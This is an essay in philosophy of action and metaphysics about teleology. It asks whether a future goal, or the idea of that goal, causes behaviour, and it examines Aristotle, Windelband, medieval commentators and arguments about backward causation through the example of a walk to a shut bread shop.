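# Teleology as End and as Design: Whether the Future Goal or the Idea of It Causes Goal-Directed Behaviour

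## What it means to explain something by its goal

Teleology is the explanation of a thing or a process by what it is for or what it leads to. Suppose a person walks to a shop to buy bread and finds the shop shut. A neighbour who asked the reason for the trip would have been satisfied with the answer "to buy bread", yet the purchase had not happened when the walk began and never did. The question is whether buying the bread or the thought of buying it caused the walk.

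The walker's goal was to have bought a loaf of bread. That state of affairs still lay in the future, even though the loaf itself may well have been on a shelf behind the locked door all along. Philosophers call such a result an end, as in "means and ends". An end in this sense is a state of the world, not anybody's thought about it.

The word "teleology" comes from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) reports that the German philosopher Christian Wolff coined it in a Latin treatise of 1728 to name the part of natural philosophy that explains the ends of things. This kind of explanation is far older than the word, and people apply it to much more than human actions. In the *Introduction* to a history of the concept, McDonough (2020) mentions hippos that lie in mud to cool themselves and lions' teeth, which are for tearing flesh.

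He also gives an example similar to the shut shop. His daughter goes into the kitchen to get a cookie, but there may be none there. Getting a cookie may be a cause of her going. It may instead explain her going without causing it, if some explanations work without giving causes. Or it may do neither, and a real explanation would mention only what went on in her brain. The choice depends a good deal on what one counts as a cause, and discussion of that question usually starts with Aristotle.

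### Aristotle's four causes

Aristotle wrote in *Physics* that people do not think they know a thing until they have grasped the "why" of it, and he distinguished four kinds of answer. The material cause is the stuff a thing consists of, such as the bronze of a statue. The formal cause is what the thing essentially is, such as the ratio of two to one for the musical octave. The efficient cause is the source of a change, such as the father of a child or a man who gives advice. The final cause is that for the sake of which something is or happens. In Aristotle's example, when asked why someone is walking about, we say "To be healthy" and think that we have given the cause.

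Modern readers tend to balk at this last item because "cause" in ordinary English now means something close to Aristotle's efficient cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* recommends thinking of a cause in his sense as a type of explanation. An efficient cause explains where a change comes from, and a final cause explains what good it serves. On that reading, calling health the cause of walking means that people walk for the sake of health, not that health sets them moving.

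Efficient and final causes can run in opposite directions between the same two things. Aristotle observes that hard work causes fitness and fitness causes hard work. Work is the source of fitness, and fitness is the end for which people work, so the explanation is not circular. In the same way, a successful walk to the shop is an efficient cause of having bread, and having bread is the final cause of the walk.

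In Aristotle's scheme, the thought of bread is probably an efficient cause, like the man who gives advice, since it is already present and sets a movement going. A final cause is different. When a sculptor makes a model, prepares a mould, then melts and pours the bronze, each stage is for the sake of the finished statue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that this explanation does not depend on anyone's beliefs, desires or intentions. Even the efficient cause, in Aristotle's most exact description, is the art of bronze-casting, not the artisan's state of mind. He could allow for the artisan's desires when explaining the peculiarities of one particular statue, but he wanted a pattern of explanation that would also apply to natural processes, where nobody intends anything.

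A passage in Plato's *Phaedo*, which McDonough quotes at length, shows why someone would want more than efficient causes. Socrates, in prison under sentence of death, objects to explaining his sitting there by his bones and sinews, since they would have been in Megara or Boeotia long ago if he had not thought it more honourable to stay. This is a good objection to an explanation by sinews alone. But Socrates replaces them with his own judgment about what is best, which is a present state of mind. The passage leaves open whether the good result explains his staying or only his opinion of it does.

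### The end and the design

The German philosopher Wilhelm Windelband (1848–1915) thought that philosophers had confused these two things for centuries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Windelband* describes him as the founder of the Baden school of neo-Kantianism, which reworked Kant's philosophy as a theory of values. He defined each of the two in a section on mechanism and teleology in *An Introduction to Philosophy* (1914).

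In the teleology of the end, the end "as the future reality, itself determines the means which precede its realisation". In the shop example, buying the bread determines that the walk takes place, even though the purchase happens after the walk. In the teleology of the design, the means are determined by "the idea of the future reality and acts of will directed thereto", which come before the means and together make up the design. The walker thought of bread, wanted it and decided to go and get some, and those states of mind produced the walk.

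Windelband called the teleology of the end "genuine and true" and the teleology of the design "false and perverse". He accepted that people have designs and that designs move them, and he listed design with pushing, pressure, heat and magnetism among the things that can set a body in motion. He objected that a design precedes its effect, as a push does, so explaining an action by a design is ordinary causal explanation and there is no reason to give it a special name. His own case for the end rests on the thought that a result can make certain earlier steps indispensable, as there can be no water without oxygen and hydrogen. Because "genuine" and "false" prejudge the matter, this report uses the neutral names "teleology of the end" and "teleology of the design".

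Nobody watching the street could tell which view was correct. Both allow that the walker had bread in mind, but they disagree about whether that idea caused the walk. An oak seedling has no ideas, as far as anyone knows, so the teleology of the design cannot explain its growth unless some mind is responsible for it. The teleology of the end does not require a mind, which is a large part of its appeal to anyone who believes that living things really do have ends.

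### The objection from the future

The obvious difficulty with treating the end as a cause is one Windelband raised himself: "how can the future, which does not yet exist, do anything?" People often treat this objection from the future as a single objection, but it contains three, and answering one may leave the others unanswered.

One objection to explaining something by its goal is that the goal does not yet exist. Pasnau (2001), in *Intentionality and Final Causes*, reports a dilemma that the medieval philosopher John Duns Scotus discussed. If an end exists, it is not an end, because ends are things not yet achieved. If it does not exist, it is a non-being, and a non-being causes nothing. Aristotle had unintentionally sharpened the problem. In the chapter that sets out the four causes, he remarks that particular causes actually at work exist for just as long as their effects, as with a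 man building a house and the house under construction. His examples there are efficient causes, and he does not explain how the remark would apply to an end.

How strong the charge is depends on one's view of time. Presentists hold that only present things exist. *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* (Kodaj, 2023) notes that, on a plausible version of this view, there are no future events, including those that will come about. Someone who thinks that next Tuesday is as real as today can reply that the buying of the bread does exist, but at a later time.

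That reply does not address the objection that the goal comes after what it is said to cause. In the seventeenth century, Spinoza objected that the doctrine of final causes turns nature upside down, since it treats what is really an effect as a cause. Pasnau illustrates the point with Spinoza's own example of a stone that falls from a roof and kills a man. If the stone fell for the sake of the man's death, then the death caused the fall that caused it. Thomas Aquinas had stated much the same objection four centuries earlier, in order to answer it. In its modern form, the objection is that teleology requires backward causation, in which a later event causes an earlier one. Some philosophers entertain this as a possibility, but Tugby writes in *Teleology* (2024) that few would say it actually happens.

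Some philosophers do seem to have held the view under attack, although Jonathan Bennett, a modern commentator on Spinoza, doubted it. If Spinoza meant only to deny that future events cause present ones, Bennett wrote, his argument was "a noisy assault on a minuscule target". Pasnau disagrees. He finds the view widespread among later medieval philosophers, who typically explained the end's influence by its presence in the agent's mind. Windelband was still defending a future cause in 1914, without that explanation.

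The remaining objection is that the goal may never exist. The walker found the shop shut and bought no bread. An event that never occurs causes nothing, even if the future is real and causes can run backwards in time. Pruss (2015), in *Final causation*, argues that if something interferes and the goal does not come about, the activity is no harder to explain than it would otherwise have been, yet a goal that doesn't exist cannot explain it. Kodaj, crediting the philosophers John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan, adds that if ends caused their means from the future, every goal-directed process would necessarily reach its goal, and plainly many do not.

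Someone who thinks the future goal causes the behaviour could say that the purchase causes the walk when the shop is open and that something else causes it when the shop is shut. This is consistent, but it implies that two walks could be identical up to the shop door, including in everything the walker thought and felt, and still have different explanations because the shopkeeper had opened on one morning and not the other. It is simpler to suppose that whatever explains the walk when the shop is shut also explains it when the shop is open.

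Another response is to appeal to a merely possible purchase, the one that would have happened if the shop had been open. Kodaj rejects a proposal of this sort, arguing that merely possible things do not act on anything. He also objects that it would place the directedness of a failed process outside the actual world, when it should belong to the thing that was striving.

Pruss has a more speculative worry that applies even when the shop is open. Explanations involve particular events, while goals are typically general. The walker wanted some bread, but a successful trip would have ended with the purchase of one particular loaf at one particular minute, and the walker was not aiming at that purchase rather than a slightly different one.

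Tugby uses cases of failure to defend teleology against the charge that it makes future events cause past ones. A knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything. A teleological explanation therefore does not require the future event to occur, and an event that never occurs cannot affect the past. This seems right as a defence of teleological explanation in general, but it does not help the teleology of the end in Windelband's sense, which requires the future reality itself to determine what comes before it. Tugby appeals instead to capabilities that things have now, and he grants that functions that are never exercised still raise hard questions about what goal-directedness is.

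None of these charges applies to the thought of bread. The thought already existed when the walker set out, and the walker had it even though the door turned out to be locked. This gives the teleology of design a clear advantage in explaining what people do. It does not yet establish that the thought caused the walk, and it does not help explain the oak seedling.

### Inner purposes and a designer of nature

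Two other disputes use the same words and are easily confused with this one. One is about whether a thing's purpose is its own or comes from outside. McDonough describes a box in his son's bedroom that once held shoes and now holds Lego. Its purpose changed because somebody put it to a new use, and the box has no purpose by itself. But when the boy goes to his room to play with the Lego, the goal is typically his own. Similarly, the purpose of the walker's bag comes from outside it, while the walker's goal is typically the walker's own.

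This distinction does not coincide with Windelband's. The walker's design is an idea in the walker's own head, so a design in Windelband's sense need not come from outside, even though the everyday word suggests a maker and a product. An inner purpose also need not involve an idea. In another of McDonough's examples, flowers might open in the morning in order to increase pollination, without having thoughts and without anyone having planned them. Whether they do so for that end is disputed, but the claim is intelligible.

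The other dispute is about whether nature has a designer. Plato explained the order of the world by analogy with the work of a craftsman. Aristotle rejected an intelligent craftsman and held that things have ends by their own nature. His best-known case is the growth of teeth, sharp in front for tearing and broad at the back for grinding. Teeth regularly grow this way, and an opponent who called the usefulness of the arrangement a coincidence would leave that regularity unexplained. Aristotle offers the end as the best explanation, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he does not claim to have proved it.

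A divine plan for the world, if there is one, precedes the world, so it is a design, and evidence for it would not support the idea that future results determine what comes before them. Windelband thought that Robert Boyle and Isaac Newton had missed this when they believed they had solved the problem of teleology by treating nature as a machine that serves God's purposes. Whether there is a designer is also a separate question from whether things have inner purposes. Kodaj excludes from his inquiry a world in which God merely arranges mechanical parts to suit himself, since the parts would then have no ends of their own. But he allows that a plant could owe its existence to God and still be directed towards ends by its own nature, unlike a television set.

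## The end itself as what determines the means

Windelband began his case for the teleology of the end by asking what makes two happenings a single event. Suppose somebody in a house says a word and then a passing locomotive whistles. The word and the whistle occur in a definite order, but they do not make up one event, because nothing connects them. When a rolling ball strikes another and sets it moving, the two motions are connected. Windelband held that necessity connects them, meaning that one state would not have been real without the other.

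### Consequence and indispensability

Time has only one dimension, so from any moment one can go only forwards or backwards. Windelband inferred that the necessity in an event can also run in either direction. If the earlier state, A, determines the later state, B, then B must follow once A is there. He called this relation consequence, with A as the cause and B as the effect. If B determines A, then A must come first for B to exist. He called this indispensability, with B as the end and A as the means.

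A condition can be enough to produce something without being indispensable to it, or the reverse. A push is enough to set an iron ball rolling, so the motion is a consequence of the push. But the push was not indispensable, because a magnet could also have moved the ball. A moderate temperature is indispensable to living things but does not produce them by itself.

In other cases, we can state the same relation starting from either the cause or the effect. We can say that when hydrogen and oxygen combine in the proportion of two to one, they form water, or that if there is to be water, they must combine in that proportion. Chemists usually start from the cause and biologists from the effect. A biologist might say that if an animal is to have differentiated sensations of light, it must have an organ like the eye at its surface. Windelband thought that stating this from the cause required adding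 the word "only", as in "only animals with such an organ have these sensations". He found the same pattern in history, where Goethe's *Faust* needed both Goethe's genius and the intellectual climate of eighteenth-century Germany.

So far these are only ways of speaking. A chemist can accept both sentences about water without believing that the water does anything to the hydrogen. Windelband needed an example in which the later state seems to determine the earlier ones, and he found it in living things.

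### The organism and the watch

A watchmaker assembles a watch from wheels that already exist, but an organism has to produce its own parts. A heart can develop and work only in an animal, and the animal needs its heart and other organs to live. Windelband credited Kant with defining an organism by this mutual dependence of whole and parts, although Kant would say only that we must regard organisms as if nature had designed them. Windelband went further and wrote that in an organic whole, the end that is to come out of it determines the beginning.

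Aristotle's *Physics* contains a similar contrast. It reports Antiphon's argument that if you planted a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, wood would come up, not a bed. Antiphon concluded that the wood is the bed's real nature and that its arrangement as a bed is incidental. Aristotle replied that a man does come from a man, so by Antiphon's own test the human form is a man's nature.

This difference between organisms and artefacts is real, and it does not depend on anyone having an idea of the result. Robert Hamerling, whom Rudolf Steiner quotes in *The Philosophy of Freedom*, wrote that a limb gets its structure from its connection with the whole body, not from an idea of it "floating somewhere in midair". But the body already exists while the limb grows, just as an oak seedling already has the root and stem on which a new leaf depends.

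Windelband moved from "the whole determines its parts" to "the end determines the beginning". The two claims are equivalent only if the whole is the full-grown oak, which does not yet exist when the first leaf opens. The seedling, which is a living whole at every stage of its growth, makes the leaf. The example is a good reason not to think of plants as watches, but it does not show that a later state determines an earlier one.

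### Three replies to the objection from the future

Windelband admitted that it looks paradoxical for the end to determine the beginning. He offered three considerations in reply, but claimed only that they weaken the objection.

Windelband argued that causation by the past is no easier to understand than causation by a future end. We cannot deduce thunder by analysing lightning. The transition feels natural where cause and effect are alike, as with push and counter-push, which is why scientists like to break a long process into many small steps of that kind. But even when one ball strikes another, nobody can deduce the second ball's motion from the first's by logic alone. David Hume had argued that we perceive only one thing after another. Windelband agreed that we cannot prove a causal connection by analysis and have to learn of it from experience.

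The comparison makes a fair point about past causes, but it addresses only whether the action of the future is comprehensible. In Windelband's own words, that action seems "not merely incomprehensible, but impossible". However mysterious the transfer of motion may be, the first ball is present at the moment of contact, whereas the purchase of the bread has not happened when the walker sets out, and never happens if the shop is shut.

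He also had two grounds for believing in ordinary causation despite its mystery, and neither carries over to ends. One is the experience of wanting to raise my arm and then raising it, in which something earlier brings about something later. The other is repetition. If acorns produce oaks and nothing else does, we should expect every oak to have once been an acorn. So although "every oak was once an acorn" is at least as regular as anything we can say about what acorns turn into, this regularity gives no reason to think that the oak also determines the acorn.

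Another of his replies appeals to a view he associated with Kant, that time belongs only to the way things appear to us. If "before" and "after" are merely forms of a limited human intellect, we should not make so much of the fact that an end comes after its means. But Windelband had already explained, earlier in the same book, that nothing can happen in a reality without time. If we remove time from the relation of cause and effect, he wrote, only a logical relation remains, like the one between a triangle and the sum of its angles, which the triangle does not bring about.

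The same must be true of ends and means. The claim that "A must come first" is meaningless if nothing comes first, so this reply removes the objection by removing teleology too. Someone who thinks that time is real, and that future events are as real as present ones, has a better answer to the charge that the end does not exist, but not to the charge that it comes too late.

Windelband's remaining reply comes from the German idealist Johann Gottlieb Fichte, who traced the prejudice against teleology to the concept of substance. People assume that a thing must already exist before anything can come about. Fichte put action first and treated things as its products. Windelband thought mental life partly supports this view, because a self forms gradually out of ideas, feelings and acts of will and is not a fixed object like an atom. If activity can come before any thing, we can conceive of an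 original action that aims at an achievement and is determined by it.

Even if Fichte was right about substance, one can state the objection entirely in terms of activities. Buying bread is an activity, and it has not happened when the walk begins. Windelband himself observed that since Galileo scientists have looked for the causes of motions in other motions, not in things. They gave up the supposed prejudice long ago, and their causes still come before their effects. Fichte's idea does support the thought that an activity can have a direction while it is going on. But then the direction is already present, and it is hard to see what is left for the future achievement to determine.

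### What a necessary condition does not show

The central step in Windelband's argument is from "A is indispensable to B" to "B determines A". "If B occurs, A came first" is logically equivalent to "if A does not come first, B does not occur". Someone who believes only in ordinary causes can accept both statements.

Windelband came close to conceding this. He wrote that when we say A must precede B, we imply that A is "the sole possible cause of B", and that we can choose means to our ends only because we already know, or think we know, what causes what. On this account, whether A is indispensable to B follows from what earlier things can produce, so B need not be a cause as well.

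The word "determines" helps to hide the gap between inferring an earlier event and explaining it. We can often infer an earlier fact from a later one, and the inference may be quite certain. In this sense a footprint determines that somebody walked past, though it did not make anybody walk, and water determines that there was hydrogen. But Windelband wanted teleology to explain why the earlier thing happened, not just to show that it did.

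If being indispensable to a result were enough to make something a means to it, there would also be far too many ends. The intellectual climate of Germany would have existed for the sake of *Faust*, and mild weather for the sake of whatever needs it. Windelband gave a partial answer when he discussed evolution. He said that a ball of gas that develops into a planetary system merely becomes more complex, and that we need a standard of value to regard a development as progress towards an end. He may be right, but then a result's value distinguishes it as an end, since many worthless results also have indispensable conditions.

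A result can be valuable and have an indispensable condition without being an end. Aristotle describes a man collecting subscriptions for a feast who goes to a certain place for some other reason and happens to get his money there. If he could have got it nowhere else, his going there was indispensable to a result he was glad of. But he did not go there for the sake of the money, and Aristotle says that he went "by chance".

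Another problem is that several means may serve the same end. The walker could have cycled to the shop or asked a neighbour to go. If the purchase could have come about in any of these ways, it does not determine that the walker walks, and something else must explain the choice. Windelband's list of the causes of motion illustrates this, as does his reference to an organ *like* the eye, since the many-lensed eyes of insects and the single-lensed eyes of people both give differentiated sensations of light.

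A defender might describe the end more exactly, as having bought the loaf at ten past nine after arriving on foot. The walk is then necessary, but only because the description now includes it, and the walker had no such exact result in mind. The defender might instead say that the end determines only that some suitable means will occur. This is consistent, but it doesn't explain why the person walked, as the account was meant to.

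Even if an end has only one possible means, the end does not guarantee that the means will occur. The means may be missing, and then the end does not occur either. Bread requires flour, for example, and this remains true in a famine, when there is neither.

The shut shop shows the same weakness. A person who is to buy bread at the counter must first get to the shop, whether it turns out to be open or shut. The objection that the goal may never exist therefore does not apply to indispensability, but only because indispensability does not depend on any actual purchase. If Windelband's explanation rests on this general requirement, the future reality plays no part in it, and if it rests on the future reality, it fails whenever the shop is shut.

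### Aristotle's necessity on a hypothesis

Windelband said that Aristotle and the German idealist Friedrich Schelling had stressed indispensability before him. Aristotle's version, in the last chapter of the second book of *Physics*, is more guarded than Windelband's.

Aristotle imagines someone who explains the wall of a house by the weight of its materials. Heavy things naturally go down, so the stones and foundations are at the bottom, the earth lies above them and the wood, as the lightest, is on top. Aristotle agrees that there would be no wall without these materials, but he thinks they explain it only as its matter. The wall comes to be in order to shelter and guard certain things. Likewise, a saw is for sawing. Sawing is a kind of dividing that requires a certain kind of teeth, which only iron will make. Aristotle calls this necessity on a hypothesis, because the iron is necessary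 only if there is to be a saw.

He compares this with geometry, where the nature of a straight line implies that the angles of a triangle equal two right angles. Production reverses the order, since what precedes the end must exist if the end is to exist. The end serves as the premise, and the materials follow from it as the conclusion. But he adds that the end is "itself a starting-point, but of the reasoning, not of the action", which fits badly with Windelband's use of him. We can infer from the house that bricks are needed, but the house does not cause anyone to lay them before it exists.

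Yet Aristotle thought the end was more than a convenient place to begin reasoning, since he writes in the same chapter that the end is the cause of the matter and not the other way round. How much this commits him to depends on what he meant by hypothetical necessity, which scholars dispute. *Hypothetical and Simple Necessity in Aristotle's Physics II.9* sets out rival readings of the wall example. On W. D. Ross's reading of 1936, the coming to be of the wall necessitates certain conditions. On another, there must be stones, earth and sticks if anyone is to have a wall. The second reading states only what a wall requires, without saying that the wall necessitates it, and this difference is the gap in Windelband's argument again. On either wording, Aristotle's remark about reasoning and action makes it unlikely that he meant that the wall produces its own conditions.

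The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reducing hypothetical necessity to a statement of conditions, because stating the conditions under which something is the case does not yet explain it. Windelband's formula, "in order for B to exist, A must precede", seems to state only a condition. Aristotle had something further in mind, because he counted a last stage as an end only if it was also best. He mocks a poet for saying of someone that "he has the end for the sake of which he was born", as if the last stage of a life had to be its purpose.

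Olesiak (2015), in *Nature and Necessity in Aristotle's "Physics"*, takes Aristotle to claim that the necessity in natural processes is hypothetical, not simple as earlier students of nature maintained. Aristotle probably still left room for ordinary necessity, in that materials behave as they must, while the end explains why these materials are here in this arrangement. He can hardly have meant that stones have no weight of their own, since he says that products need materials with "a necessary nature".

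### Ends without deliberation

Houses and saws have makers who know what they want, so they cannot show by themselves that nature has ends. Aristotle thought that ends determine means in nature too. Swallows build nests, spiders make webs, and plants send their roots down for nourishment and grow leaves to shade their fruit, all without inquiring or deliberating. Some of his contemporaries wondered whether spiders and ants work by intelligence, but Aristotle saw no need to suppose so, because art does not deliberate either. If the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, he wrote, the wood would produce ships by nature. His best illustration is a doctor who treats himself, and so is both the source of the healing and the one healed.

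Aristotle defends the comparison by arguing that earlier steps are related to later ones in the same way in both art and nature. If nature made houses, it would go through the steps that builders go through now, and since the builders' steps are for the sake of the house, nature's would be too. This argument is not conclusive, because two processes can have the same steps in the same order for different reasons. An opponent will say that the builders' steps are for the sake of the house only because the builders want one.

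In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas read Aristotle's shipbuilding passage as a case of design. According to Pasnau's *Teleology in the Later Middle Ages* (2020), Aquinas supposed that a craftsman need not deliberate because he has already done so, and that the art could get into the wood only if the shipbuilder could put it there, as God puts a direction into natural things. Pasnau thinks that Aristotle himself meant to do without any outside guidance, and Aristotle's example of the doctor who treats himself supports this view. But Aquinas was right to ask what makes a plant's growth tend towards one result and not another if no mind is involved.

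### Whether Aristotle's end lies in the future

Aristotle's answer is the form, which makes a thing the kind of thing it is. In living things, he says, the form and the end are one, and the source of the change is the same in species as they are, "for man generates man". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's explanation of this slogan, we can understand human generation only in light of its result, a fully developed human being, and the process continues after birth until the person reaches their prime. A fully developed human being also starts the process. On Aristotle's account of reproduction, the father supplies the form and the mother supplies the matter.

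The same holds for an oak. The tree that a seedling may become lies in the future, and will never exist if a deer eats the seedling, but the form of an oak already exists in the parent tree. If that form guides the seedling's growth, Aristotle does not need anything in the future to act, and he can allow for failure. He says that nature makes mistakes, just as writers misspell words and doctors pour out the wrong dose. He treats monstrous births as failed attempts at an end, and attributes them to an earlier corruption of something corresponding to the seed.

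Aristotle therefore gives Windelband little support. Windelband refused to count design as true teleology because a design precedes its effect and so is just another cause. But in Aristotle's account of generation, the form in the parent also precedes the offspring, so by Windelband's standard the account would be causal explanation with a different kind of cause. Even the highest end in Aristotle's system is not in the future. Åkerlund's *Models of Finality* connects the ends of natural things with the unmoved mover, which is fully actual and never changes, so nothing has to bring it about.

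If Aristotle was offering explanations rather than causes in the modern sense, then criticizing his understanding of causality is misplaced, according to the Wabash Center's *The Four Causes*. This answers the charge that he made future trees act on seedlings. But Nathanael Stein, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that Aristotle's causes explain because some elements of the natural world explain others. If so, we can still ask which element the end is, and whether it is present when the seedling grows.

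Once the form is in place, it is also unclear what the end adds. The fourteenth-century philosopher John Buridan considered a swallow that mates, builds a nest and lays eggs. In a passage that Åkerlund quotes, he says that the swallow's own form and nature, together with the heavens and God, determine it to do these things, and that the future chicks do not. William of Ockham, writing in the same century, went further. Pasnau reports his view that someone who followed reason alone would see no place in nature for the question "for the sake of what?". On this view, the nature of fire is enough to explain why it heats wood and does not cool it.

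Åkerlund traces the dispute with Buridan to a disagreement about change. For Aristotle, change is the realisation of a potential that a thing already has. Bricks are buildable before anyone builds with them. Building is that potential being fulfilled, and it ends once the house stands. Reference to the house is part of what it is for the bricks to be buildable, even if the house is never finished. Buridan held that what is merely potential does not exist and so cannot cause anything, which meant that for him there was no such present feature for the end to belong to. If Aristotle was right about potentials, as some modern defenders of powers believe, a seedling can be directed towards a mature oak now without the future oak having to cause anything.

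## Whether a later event could bring about an earlier one

If buying the bread at ten past nine caused the walk that began at nine, that would be backward causation. David Hume defined a cause as "an object followed by another", which rules this out. But a definition cannot settle what is possible, and philosophers have argued since the 1950s over whether backward causation is contradictory or merely doesn't happen.

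Nobody can change the past in the sense of making something that happened not have happened. This is no objection to backward causation, because ordinary causes do not change the future in that sense either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001), a cause makes the future what it will be rather than changing it, and a later cause would likewise have made the past what it was. There was only ever one morning, and the purchase would be part of the reason it included a walk, without having replaced a morning at home.

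Anyone who believes in backward causation also needs a way to tell causes from effects without asking which came first. *From Teleology to Backward Causation* (Poręba, 2024) adapts David Lewis's analysis, on which an effect would not have occurred without its cause. In backward causation, the earlier event would not have occurred without the later one, and no chain of causes would lead from the earlier event to the later. The second condition rules out cases like a gunshot and the pull of the trigger. If the gun had not fired, nobody would have pulled the trigger, but this is true only because pulling triggers makes guns fire. The walk to the shop meets neither condition, because the walker set out on the morning when there was no purchase, and on other mornings the walk helps to bring the purchase about.

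### Preventing the later event

The best-known argument against backward causation comes from a 1956 article by Max Black. Black imagines that Houdini announces whether a penny will land heads or tails, somebody tosses it a minute later, and Houdini is always right. The announcement has no influence on the toss, the two have no common cause, and nothing earlier explains the announcement, so the toss might seem to cause it. But once Houdini has spoken, we can put the penny away, and then the announcement has occurred without its supposed cause. We could also learn to toss the penny so that it lands the opposite way. If we succeed, Houdini is no longer always right. If we cannot, his announcement must be influencing the toss, which would be strange but would be forward causation. Philosophers call this the bilking argument because "bilk" means "cheat", and the experimenter deprives the effect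 of its supposed cause.

Garrett (2022), in *Max Black and Backwards Causation*, replies that events of the same kind can have different causes on different occasions. For example, a second switch may keep a light on when the usual one is off. Similarly, on days when we put the penny away, that act might cause the earlier announcement. If we could toss the penny the opposite way but never do, Houdini's record remains perfect. If we sometimes do, the tosses may still cause his announcements on the other days.

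Garrett admits that his proposal is "wildly disjunctive", because a forgetful tosser or a bolt of lightning could also prevent the toss, and each would then have to cause the earlier announcement. But Black claimed that backward causation was impossible, so one consistent story is enough to refute him.

The proposal is much less useful for explaining goals. People often thwart one another's goals after the behaviour has begun, which amounts to Black's experiment. A shopkeeper who locks up while the walker is on the way prevents the purchase after the walk has begun. On Garrett's model, we could say that locking the door caused the walk. This may be consistent, but the walker did not set out for the sake of a locked door. If we defend backward causation in this way, the later cause is no longer the goal.

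### Dummett's dancing chief

In *Bringing About the Past*, Michael Dummett (1964) considers the question from the point of view of someone trying to influence the past. He holds that if one event causes another and we can bring about the cause, it must make sense to do so in order to produce the effect. Backward causation would therefore allow people to act in order to make something have happened earlier.

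Dummett's most natural example is a parent who hears on the radio that a ship sank two hours ago with few survivors, and who prays that a son on board was one of them. One might object that the son has either drowned or survived, so the prayer is either useless or superfluous. Dummett points out that the same reasoning would show there is no point in going to an air-raid shelter, because a bomb is either going to kill you or not, so your precautions are either useless or superfluous. Most people reject this argument about the future, so they need some other reason for rejecting the prayer.

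Dummett looks for a case in which a later event could bring about an earlier one by imagining a tribe whose young men go on a lion hunt. They travel for two days, hunt for two and spend two returning. The chief dances for all six days to make them brave, although the hunt is over after four. When we object, the chief replies that a previous chief danced for only four days, with disastrous results.

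Suppose a man believes that his dancing makes it more likely that a group of young men were brave earlier. We can challenge him to dance after observers have reported that the young men were cowards. If he dances and the report is true, the dance has failed on that occasion. If he finds that his limbs will not move, it looks as though the cowardice prevents the dance, not that the dance produces bravery. But he might dance and then learn that the observers had lied and the young men had been brave. If this happened often enough, he could go on believing both that his dancing makes their earlier bravery more likely and that he can dance whenever he chooses. He would, however, have to give up the belief that he can find out what happened independently of what he now intends to do.

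Dummett knew of no argument that would force the chief to give up one of the other beliefs instead. Garrett (2016), in *Dummett on Bringing About the Past*, agrees that bringing about the past makes sense, but denies that we have to restrict the agent's knowledge in this way. Even if Dummett is right, he has only described what the world would have to be like for the chief to be reasonable. In our world, a decision to dance does not tend to show that yesterday's witnesses were lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no observed phenomenon seems to require backward causation, although some physicists and philosophers use it to interpret quantum mechanics.

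### If all times are equally real

Backward causation also requires the future to be real. Eternalism meets this requirement because it holds that all times are equally real. Presentism does not, since it holds that only the present is real, and neither does the growing block theory, which holds that only the past and present are.

Eternalism therefore weakens the charge that the goal does not exist. Presentists may also have trouble pressing that charge, because last night's frost no longer exists, yet it caused the ice on the lake this morning. A presentist can answer that the frost acted while it was present and left its effects behind, whereas the purchase has not yet been able to act. That answer is reasonable, but it concerns the order of events and so belongs to the charge that the goal comes too late.

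Eternalism does not answer that charge, because a later event can be real without influencing anything earlier. Suppose it is true today that a woman will visit her parents tomorrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the visit *determinate* because it occurs at its own time, but the visit is *determined* today only if something today is sufficient to bring it about. An eternalist can say that the visit makes today's statement about it true without affecting today's events.

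Goals raise a particular difficulty because a goal, if all goes well, is usually an effect of the behaviour it is supposed to cause, whereas a backward cause need not be an effect of what it causes. If the purchase caused the walk, then on a successful morning each would cause the other. Hugh Mellor argued in 1991 that such loops are impossible, using a definition on which a cause makes its effect more probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a counterexample with a set of probabilities that we can apply to the walker. Of ten imaginary mornings, seven include both a walk and a purchase of bread, one includes only a walk, one only a purchase, and one neither. The chance of a purchase is 7/8 with a walk and 1/2 without one, and the chance of a walk is likewise 7/8 with a purchase and 1/2 without one. Each makes the other more probable, so a loop is consistent by Mellor's own definition.

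This is a fair reply to Mellor, but it does little to make the loop believable. If one event makes another more probable in this sense, it follows arithmetically that the second also makes the first more probable. The same figures would fit a world in which people simply walk to shops to buy bread, so a definition that counts them as evidence of a loop probably leaves out something important about causes.

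Eternalism, if anything, strengthens the objection that the goal may never exist. A believer in the growing block can say that the outcome was still open when the walker left home for the shut shop. For an eternalist, it was already a fact at nine o'clock that the walker would buy nothing.

### A later cause need not be a goal

Even if backward causation occurs, an event is not an end merely because it causes something earlier. In Black's example, nobody would suppose that Houdini speaks for the sake of the toss. The toss would cause what he said even if he had no interest in whether anybody tossed the penny.

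Dummett's example raises a more serious problem, because the chief's goal, the young men's bravery, comes first, and the later dance is his means of achieving it. If the purchase caused the walk in the same way, it would make sense to buy bread in order to have walked to the shop. But the neighbour who asked about the trip learned that the walker was walking in order to buy bread. So if we connect causes with intentions as Dummett does, a later cause is a possible means to its earlier effect, with that effect as the end.

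Poręba nevertheless thinks that teleology and backward causation belong together. Like Windelband, he takes a final cause to be the end itself and not an earlier plan, but he recognises that a failed action had a purpose even though its end never came about. He therefore suggests that some other feature of the future, perhaps the probabilities of various outcomes, influences what people do and makes it seem to them as if the desired result were already there. He compares this with the horizon, where the curvature of the Earth and the behaviour of light make us see a line that does not exist.

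The comparison is ingenious, but we can trace what light does between the sea and the eye. Nobody has traced anything similar from future probabilities to a walker's legs, and Poręba postpones explaining how probabilities could be causes. We also cannot tell from probabilities which outcome is the goal. On the morning when the shop was shut, the walker was much more likely to end up with tired feet than with bread, but the goal was still bread.

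Poręba suggests that those who reject future causes could instead revise their view of what it is to have a concept. Someone who answers "12" when asked for 5 plus 7 may later answer other sums so oddly that we doubt whether they had the concept of addition. Whether they have it now may therefore depend partly on what they do later. If Poręba is right, the same might be true of whether the walker had the concept of bread. But this dependence need not be causal. For example, whether today's swim is the first of many depends on later swims, even though those swims have no effect on today's.

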